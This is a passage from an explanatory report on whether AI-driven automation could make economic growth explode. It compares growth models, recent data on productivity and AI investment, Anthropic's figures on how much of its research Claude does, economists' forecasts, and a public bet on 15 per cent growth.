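At σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 1.75 per cent would be enough for growth to eventually explode. The estimated rate is 1.7 per cent, but it comes from a language model's answers about the past and could easily be wrong by more than the 0.05-point difference. At σ = 0.5, the value Charles Jones uses in his work with Korinek, a rate of 1.7 per cent does lead to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti's evidence therefore can't settle whether growth will eventually explode. Their finding that growth accelerates slowly is more reliable, because growth is nearly the same for decades whether Φ is slightly above or slightly below 1.

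### How 13 per cent of tasks could be enough

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different result. In its model, growth explodes once AI does about 13 per cent of the tasks that people now do in every sector, including research. Korinek, one of the four economists, did this work at the University of Virginia and has since joined Anthropic's research institute.

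Their model has several kinds of research, and progress in one speeds up the others. Better chips and better software both increase the amount of work AI can do, and AI then helps design the next chips and software. Jones and Tonetti's model has only one stock of ideas, so chips can't improve faster than everything else.

Chips matter so much because research on them has yielded unusually large gains. Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that research effort on chips doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of research effort has produced only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

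A simplified version with round numbers shows how this lowers the threshold. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, σ is 1, and the amount of AI labour doubles. The consequences, in doublings, are:

| What improves | Doublings |
|---|---|
| Chips | 5f |
| AI software, if one doubling of effort yields one doubling of efficiency | f |
| Output, which pays for more chips | f |
| Total increase in AI labour | 7f |

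The loop sustains itself if 7f is more than 1, so f must exceed 14 per cent, close to the 13 per cent in the full model. In that model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in final goods production. Automating 8 per cent of tasks everywhere is enough to double the growth rate. In another simulation, with software research fully automated and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

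All these figures depend on σ = 1. In their plain-language summary, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks from tasks only people can do, though they consider such bottlenecks important.

At σ = 1, an extra per cent of AI labour always adds f per cent to research effort, however much AI labour there already is. With weak links, that contribution shrinks as AI labour grows. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of the tasks and at first accounts for 20 per cent of the value of the work. At σ = 0.5, this share falls to 14 per cent, the threshold in the simplified version, once AI labour has grown by half. By the time AI labour has grown tenfold, the share is only 2.4 per cent and the loop has lost most of its effect. At σ = 0.3, the share falls to the threshold after AI labour has grown by just 19 per cent.

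The loop can continue only if AI keeps taking over new tasks. To hold the share at 14 per cent with σ at 0.5, AI must do 39 per cent of all tasks by the time AI labour has grown tenfold, and 67 per cent by the time it has grown a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. If AI labour grew at that pace, it would increase tenfold in just under two years, and automation would have to rise from 20 to 39 per cent of tasks in that time.

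Much of the gap between the two papers therefore comes from σ. Without weak links, 13 per cent is enough to sustain explosive growth. With them, it is enough only for a short burst unless automation continues very quickly. Davidson and colleagues agree, and show that growth can still explode despite weak links if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Beyond σ, the papers disagree mainly about the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti base on past rates.

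Whether growth explodes also depends on how a model treats chips. Aghion and colleagues' model has no separate chip industry, and in it automating 13 per cent of tasks would fall far short of causing an explosion, even at σ = 1. Chips could also contribute less to the feedback loop if they approach physical limits and research on them yields smaller improvements.

### Fast growth despite weak links

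In simulations using GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, growth passes 20 per cent with only 30 per cent of tasks automated. Growth is this fast even though the tasks are complements, with a σ of about 0.6, mainly because AI labour, unlike human labour, expands with investment, and the model's investors invest heavily in it.

The model calculates that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, around a quarter of world output. The Stargate project, one of the largest actual commitments, was $500 billion. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so even huge investments would be worthwhile if they brought full automation sooner. But investors did not invest on this scale, and Epoch AI is not sure why.

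The default simulation also predicted growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Epoch AI considered extremely unlikely. The developers therefore added three assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers can't change tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 per cent when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks.

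Some critics find GATE too aggressive because it leaves out slow adoption by firms, the need for robots, and market power. Others find it too cautious because it assumes that AI can't rapidly improve its own software without more computing and that general productivity doesn't grow. GATE usefully shows that a σ below 1 doesn't by itself guarantee slow growth. It is a weak forecast, though, because the speed of the growth it predicts depends on investment that has not happened.

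### What the slow forecasts may leave out

Coey argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI, and suggests several changes. We can use the formula for Φ to see how much some of them would matter.

One objection is that real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the savings are largest, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model each idea improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. If ideas raised people's productivity on their remaining tasks twice as much as in the model, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.12. But companies had the same incentive in the past, and the historical estimates already include the results. The objection is therefore strong only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to address than they used to be.

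Coey also doubts that the idea equation will stay the same. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would push Φ above 1, and raising φ to −1 would bring Φ to 1.43. Nobody has measured φ or λ for research done largely by AI.

The case for treating AI separately from other machines is stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's fast version, which they describe as extreme, machines improve by about 10 per cent a year. AI is improving much faster. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, a threefold improvement every year. Weak links limit how much this adds to output while AI does the same tasks, but AI will probably also take over new tasks sooner because it is improving so fast.

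Adding a separate stock of digital workers, another of Coey's suggestions, would change little in Jones and Tonetti's model if they did only the tasks that machines already do. Machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, and the economy can build more of them. Digital workers would make a large difference if they could do the bottleneck tasks, but assuming that is the same as assuming faster automation.

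AI could also help people with tasks it can't do alone. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people improve by 0.5 per cent a year. If AI tools raised that to 2 per cent, and labour earned 58 per cent of income, productivity growth would be about 0.9 percentage points higher, even without further automation.

These objections all point toward faster growth than in the private-business version. In the fastest scenario of Jones and Tonetti's draft, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. In a blog post about the draft, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he or she expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

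Automating research may also speed up progress more slowly at first. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that forecasters usually judge whether AI research could explode by comparing past progress in algorithms with the growth of research effort, but that effort grew gradually. A company that suddenly has ten times as many AI researchers can't necessarily move ten times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

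The idea equation shows why historical data can't settle this. The data for the whole economy fit a λ of 1 and a φ of −2 as well as they fit a λ of 0.5 and a φ of −0.5. Both pairs imply the same long-run gain from a given increase in research. Yet a sudden tenfold increase in research effort would at first make progress ten times as fast under the first pair and only about three times as fast under the second.

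### How much research AI did in 2026

AI companies are a good place to look for the loop because much of their research is software. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its AI system, Claude, was writing a large majority of the code the company added to its products and internal systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company found that its research was significantly faster as a result, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

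Bottlenecks would produce this result. If the total speed-up is less than twofold, Benjamin Jones's formula at σ = 0.5 implies that the tasks AI does at practically no cost made up less than 30 per cent of research spending. Writing code was evidently a smaller part of the work than one would expect from the amount of code.

A month later, Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported a broader measure. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. According to its post on the method, Claude's share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work that Claude led, so the figure overstates full automation. Even if AI had fully taken over a quarter of human research tasks, the speed-up would be at most fourfold, based on Benjamin Jones's table.

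The increase within six months is more striking than the level. In the simplified version of Davidson and colleagues' loop, with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, growth explodes once AI does about 70 per cent of software research. That threshold again assumes σ = 1. If the share keeps rising at a similar pace, it could reach the threshold soon.

AI has also improved at research judgement, which many economists treat as a human task. Charles Jones argues that people must still decide which hypothesis to test. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat human judgement as indispensable for some research tasks, especially where data are sparse. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement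 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This is a narrower test than choosing a research question, but it is direct evidence that AI is getting better at a likely bottleneck.

Benjamin Jones thinks an extremely capable AI could speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because thinking is nearly all of the work. Once someone has posed a mathematical problem, the hardest step is usually finding a proof, and a computer can easily check a formal proof. An AI that can find proofs therefore takes over the hardest step, even if people still choose which problems to study.

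Much other research is limited by how long physical experiments take. If a new drug takes three years to design and seven years to test in patients, even an AI that designs drugs instantly only shortens the total from ten years to seven, which makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to make trials fewer or shorter, or replace them with reliable simulations, and skill at mathematics is little evidence that it can.

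Counting results can also miss changes in what researchers study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by almost 5 per cent. The scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive anyway, so the threefold difference does not measure what AI adds.

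In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI can at first encourage companies to combine ideas from distant fields. But as AI takes over more research tasks, rivals replace each invention sooner, and companies may turn to safer, smaller improvements. Ideas can still accumulate faster because inventions come more often, though in some simulations the inventions become so incremental that knowledge grows more slowly.

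## What the accounts show so far and what forecasters expect

If AI were about to make growth accelerate, economic statistics should show signs of it beforehand. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) proposed six tests for an economic singularity, a point after which advances in information technology and AI make growth rise rapidly. He did not think one was near. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary of the paper, his tests pointed to no singularity before 2100, partly because productivity growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up if a singularity were approaching.

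The newest data give a more mixed picture:

| Nordhaus's test | Sign of a coming acceleration | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Most estimates are below 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Output per hour up 2.1% in a year, close to past averages |
| Capital share | Rising toward 100% | Rising slowly, about 46% of nonfarm business output |
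| Capital relative to output | Rising faster and faster | Almost flat in 2025: capital input up 2.7%, output up 2.6% |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rising | Rising |
| Productivity gains that the accounts miss | Rising | No regular data |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that productivity grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives averages of 2.3 per cent a year for 1947–2007 and 1.6 per cent since. Productivity is therefore growing faster than its average since 2007, but no faster than its average over the previous six decades.

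The capital share is rising so slowly that, at its average pace since the early 1950s, it would take more than 350 years to reach 100 per cent. On a broader measure, labour's share is at a record low. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of all US income in the third quarter, which could make 2026 the first full year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is lower than labour's 54.1 per cent of nonfarm business output partly because it excludes self-employed earnings.

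The ratio of capital to output is a doubtful test because it could move either way. A building boom raises it, but in the AK economy, where machines do everything, it would fall from 2.86 to 1 if yearly output per dollar of machines rose from $0.35 to $1. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* drops the test for this reason. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests and adds nine other series, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 the lab rated two of the twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

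Those ratings are easier to reach than they look. The lab compares each series with simulations in which its earlier trend went flat after 2010. A value above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80 per cent as mild. A series that simply continues an old upward trend can therefore score as strong. The lab's notes describe both strong indicators, the capital share and the share of software and research in the capital stock, as continuing such trends. Both were rising long before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about AI. Even if every series had stayed flat, about one in five, or two to three of the twelve, would rate as mild or strong by chance.

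### Building AI and using it

AI can add to GDP in two ways. When a company builds a data centre in the United States, the construction work and any American-made equipment count as output that year, even if nobody ever uses the building. Later, AI may raise productivity by letting businesses produce more with the same labour and capital.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review for the Federal Reserve Board carried out mostly in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply, while AI's effect on total productivity still appeared small. AI use is growing fast, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Carollo and colleagues still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

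Five companies do most of the building. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives forecasts of their capital spending in 2026: $200 billion at Amazon, $180 billion at Alphabet, $175 billion at Microsoft, $135 billion at Meta and $65 billion at Oracle. The total of $755 billion equals 2.4 per cent of US GDP, whereas telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent in the late 1990s.

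GDP growth depends on how much this spending rises, rather than on its level:

| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Increase over the previous year | Increase as a share of the previous year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $381 billion | $155 billion | 0.5% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | $374 billion | 1.2% |
| 2027 (Wachter and Wachter's estimate) | $1,090 billion | $335 billion | 1.1% |

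The last column shows roughly how many percentage points the spending would add to growth if all of it went to American producers and prices stayed the same. If the companies spent $755 billion again in 2027, their spending would still exceed 2 per cent of GDP but would add nothing to growth that year.

The contribution to GDP growth is smaller than the table suggests. The companies report worldwide totals, which include some data centres in other countries and some spending on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Much of the equipment is also imported. If a data centre costs $100 million, including $60 million for foreign chips, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million. If 60 per cent of all the extra spending in 2026 went to imports, the contribution to growth would fall from 1.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

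### Why estimates of AI's part in growth differ

Estimates of how much US growth comes from AI vary widely. *AI will drive the economy in 2026, for better or worse* (Naroff, 2026) attributes about a quarter of growth in the first half of 2025 to AI-related spending. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate for late 2025 by the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports one by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports the highest figure, which comes from Business Today.

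| Estimate | Period | AI's part in US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | About one-fifth, or 0.4 points |
| Naroff | First half of 2025 | About a quarter |
| Oxford Economics | Reported in August 2026 | About a third |
| Business Today | Year to September 2026 | 1.39 points |

Income per person grew by about 2 per cent in the year to September 2026, so total GDP probably grew by about 2.5 per cent. On that basis, 1.39 points would be more than half of all growth.

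Some of the spread in the estimates reflects how quickly investment rose between 2025 and 2026. The rest comes from choices about what to count. An estimate that includes all AI equipment without subtracting imports can be more than twice as high as one that subtracts them. Estimates may also include indirect effects. The Wall Street Journal report behind the Oxford Economics figure mentions households that spend more because AI companies' shares have made them richer.

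An estimate also depends on what the economy would have done without AI. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan Chase, warns in the same report that AI may be squeezing out other activity. Suppose data centres add $100 billion of construction, but $40 billion worth of homes go unbuilt because electricians are busy. AI-related construction is then $100 billion, but total output is only $60 billion higher than it would have been without AI.

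Rising prices can also make spending grow faster than real investment. Carollo and colleagues report large price increases for data-centre inputs such as memory chips. If a company spends 20 per cent more on chips and their price has risen by 20 per cent, it gets no more chips than before, and its real investment has not grown.

The accounts may also miss part of what AI companies produce. An opinion piece in the IMF's magazine points out that companies often record the cost of training a model as a current expense instead of an investment, even though they use the model afterwards. Its author concludes that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution by including huge spending on construction, but understate its wider effects on productivity.

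### Has productivity taken off?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, disagrees with the Federal Reserve economists about productivity. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his view that US productivity growth roughly doubled to about 2.7 per cent in 2025, as AI entered a "harvest phase". He theorises that a major technology makes productivity follow a J-curve. Firms first spend time and money training staff and reorganising work. The accounts record these costs but not the value of the new methods, so measured productivity is low at this stage and rises once firms use the new methods.

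Later data favour the Federal Reserve economists. Growth in output per hour had slowed to 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and in July Brynjolfsson's own lab rated productivity growth as neutral evidence. The J-curve could still be right, since it predicts weak productivity figures in the early years. But that also makes it hard to test, because both low and high numbers fit it until the harvest is supposed to be over.

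GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026) puts the previous quarter at 2.2 per cent. The two quarters average about 3.2 per cent, and the construction boom accounts for part of that growth, so the single quarter at 4.3 per cent is not a sign of takeoff either.

### What the forecasts assume

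Forecasts for the coming decade range from ordinary growth to an economy that doubles every year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects many of them. Acemoglu, at the cautious end, estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 points a year to TFP growth. Two forecasts from 2023 fall in the middle. Goldman Sachs economists predicted 1.5 extra points of growth a year, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek predicted 2.8. People who work on AI often go much higher. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 per cent growth a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, thinks growth could reach 30 per cent or more.

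*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to sort such forecasts. An invention like the light bulb has a one-time effect on the level of output, but technologies that lead to further inventions or improve research itself can raise growth for much longer. In his estimate, Acemoglu treats AI like the light bulb, whereas Amodei expects it to compress decades of scientific progress into a few years.

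#### Anthropic's three scenarios

The scenarios for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues show what different assumptions about AI use imply. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) summarises the results:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
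| Average extra growth per year from 2024 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Unemployment | Hardly affected | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, the gains arrive late, which the averages don't show. GDP growth reaches 15 per cent in 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent by then. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other jobs end up 34 per cent higher, because the model has no robots to compete for physical work. AI speeds up research only a little in the model, adding well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, an estimate Korinek and colleagues consider a lower bound.

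So Amodei's forecast matches only the most extreme of his own company's scenarios. Moll and Imas use this point to support a baseline of 4 to 5 per cent growth over the next 10 to 15 years. They stress that the figure is very uncertain and don't present it as a forecast.

#### Inferring growth from investment

Wachter and Wachter start from the companies' spending instead of tasks. Investment on this scale makes sense only if profits rise to match, and they calculate that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times as productive. That jump alone would raise GDP by 5 per cent by 2030. They then suppose a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. Depending on how many of these occur, the total gain by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points.

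This method uses the expectations of companies that know their customers and have a lot of money at stake, which task-based estimates ignore. But the companies could be wrong, and the result depends on the model. Spending that suggests a bet on a historic boom in this model looks extremely cautious in GATE, Epoch AI's simulation. In GATE, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, more than 60 times what the five companies spent.

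#### What economists and AI workers say in surveys

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5 per cent, about half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecasts. This includes the AI companies' employees, so the forecasts of 10 per cent or more that are common among prominent people in AI are not typical of the industry.

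The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists still forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050. Respondents knew that regulation and slow adoption could delay the effects, but this forecast requires delays or bottlenecks that still restrain growth 20 years after the machines arrive. That is possible if people must still do essential tasks, though it is a much stronger assumption than the slow adoption over 10 to 15 years that Moll and Imas expect.

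Researchers disagree about why forecasts differ so much. Cunningham attributes most of the gap to beliefs about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues surveyed experts and found that most of the gap in long-run forecasts comes instead from different beliefs about the economic effects of the same AI progress. Opinions also varied more within each group of experts than between groups. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two sides start from different beliefs about the world in general. The survey by Karger and colleagues is the best evidence of the three because it asked about AI progress and its effects separately. It implies that more impressive AI systems won't by themselves make the forecasts converge.

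A few forecasts depend on how autonomously AI acts or which new goods appear, rather than on how fast AI progresses. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a world where AI acts autonomously with one where it remains a tool for people. In its simulations, autonomous AI adds an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth. The median is lower, at 2.6 points, because a minority of very fast simulations pull the average up. Trammell thinks that even in an economy with robots that can do everything and build copies of themselves, measured growth could explode or stay low, depending on which new goods appear.

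### The bet on 15 per cent growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and four others bet money on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. The peak is the highest level in any quarter that ended at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

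| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The stakes rise with inflation, and the bet settles as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying quarter. If it publishes none, the slow-growth side wins in early 2034. EconoTimes reported larger stakes and more participants in November, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side. Robin Hanson, whose work on growth modes suggested that the economy might one day double within days, is on the slow-growth side.

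At odds of four to one, the fast side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent. It may need a higher chance to find the bet worthwhile, because if it wins, the country will be much richer and an extra $100,000 will probably matter less to the winners. The bet therefore suggests that the fast side puts the probability above 20 per cent and the other side puts it lower.

The threshold is high enough that the side betting on slower growth could win even if AI transforms the economy. Growth of 10 per cent a year until 2033 would be far above Moll and Imas's baseline, but Moll would still win the bet. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 per cent in 2030, but if the population grows by 0.7 per cent, GDP per person rises by only about 14.2 per cent. The bet clearly tests whether growth will be explosive, but not whether it will be closer to 2 or to 10 per cent.

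### Which data would separate the views first

GDP growth in 2026 and 2027 will be weak evidence of whether AI is raising productivity. The data-centre boom raises growth whether or not AI makes anyone more productive, and Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly diverge before 2028. Elon Musk guesses that growth in 2027 will exceed 3.3 per cent, but the construction boom could help push it above that level even without higher productivity.

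TFP is more informative because it subtracts the contribution of new machines and buildings, but small changes in it are hard to detect. Suppose annual TFP growth varies randomly by about 1 percentage point around a known trend. The extra 2.1 points a year in the extreme scenario would stand out within about a year. The 0.5 points in the substantial scenario would take about 16 years to distinguish from chance, and the 0.12 points in the modest scenario would take centuries. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* likewise describes such an effect as hard to see in macroeconomic data.

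Individual industries should provide evidence sooner. Software is an early test of whether bottlenecks persist, because AI already writes a great deal of code. In Demirer and colleagues' study, 17 times as much code led to only 30 per cent more releases. If releases and the use of new software start to catch up with the amount of code, the argument for slow growth will lose its best current example. If they continue to lag even though AI can also review and test code, forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade will look much less plausible.

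Wages and unemployment could also distinguish Anthropic's scenarios earlier than GDP does. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, while pay for electricians and builders rises quickly. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on early-career workers, but only small and mixed effects on employment overall. A wide pay gap between cognitive and physical work by 2028 would be hard to reconcile with the modest scenario.

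The Stanford lab tracks a more direct sign of machines that build machines. It calculates the share of spending on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counting the whole supply chain. If an industry could supply itself without human labour, that share would be 100 per cent. For electronics it is flat or falling slightly, so the data do not yet show self-supplying industries beginning to appear.

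Interest rates could react before any of these, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer soon has little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) calculate that if everyone were certain growth would rise from 2 to 30 per cent, real interest rates would rise from 3 to 31 per cent. In their data, real rates have never exceeded 5 per cent. The Stanford lab calls current rates elevated but not far outside their historical range.

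Investors are clearly not certain of explosive growth, but they may still think it possible. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is about 7 per cent a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because people also save more when the future is so uncertain. Moderate rates are therefore only weak evidence that investors don't expect rapid growth. A sharp rise in real rates would be strong evidence that they do, unless government borrowing or monetary policy caused it.

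Another test will come when data-centre spending levels off and stops adding to growth. If GDP growth then falls back toward 2 per cent, most of AI's contribution in 2025 and 2026 came from building data centres. If growth stays at 4 per cent or more for several years without another investment boom, the most likely reason will be higher productivity from using AI.
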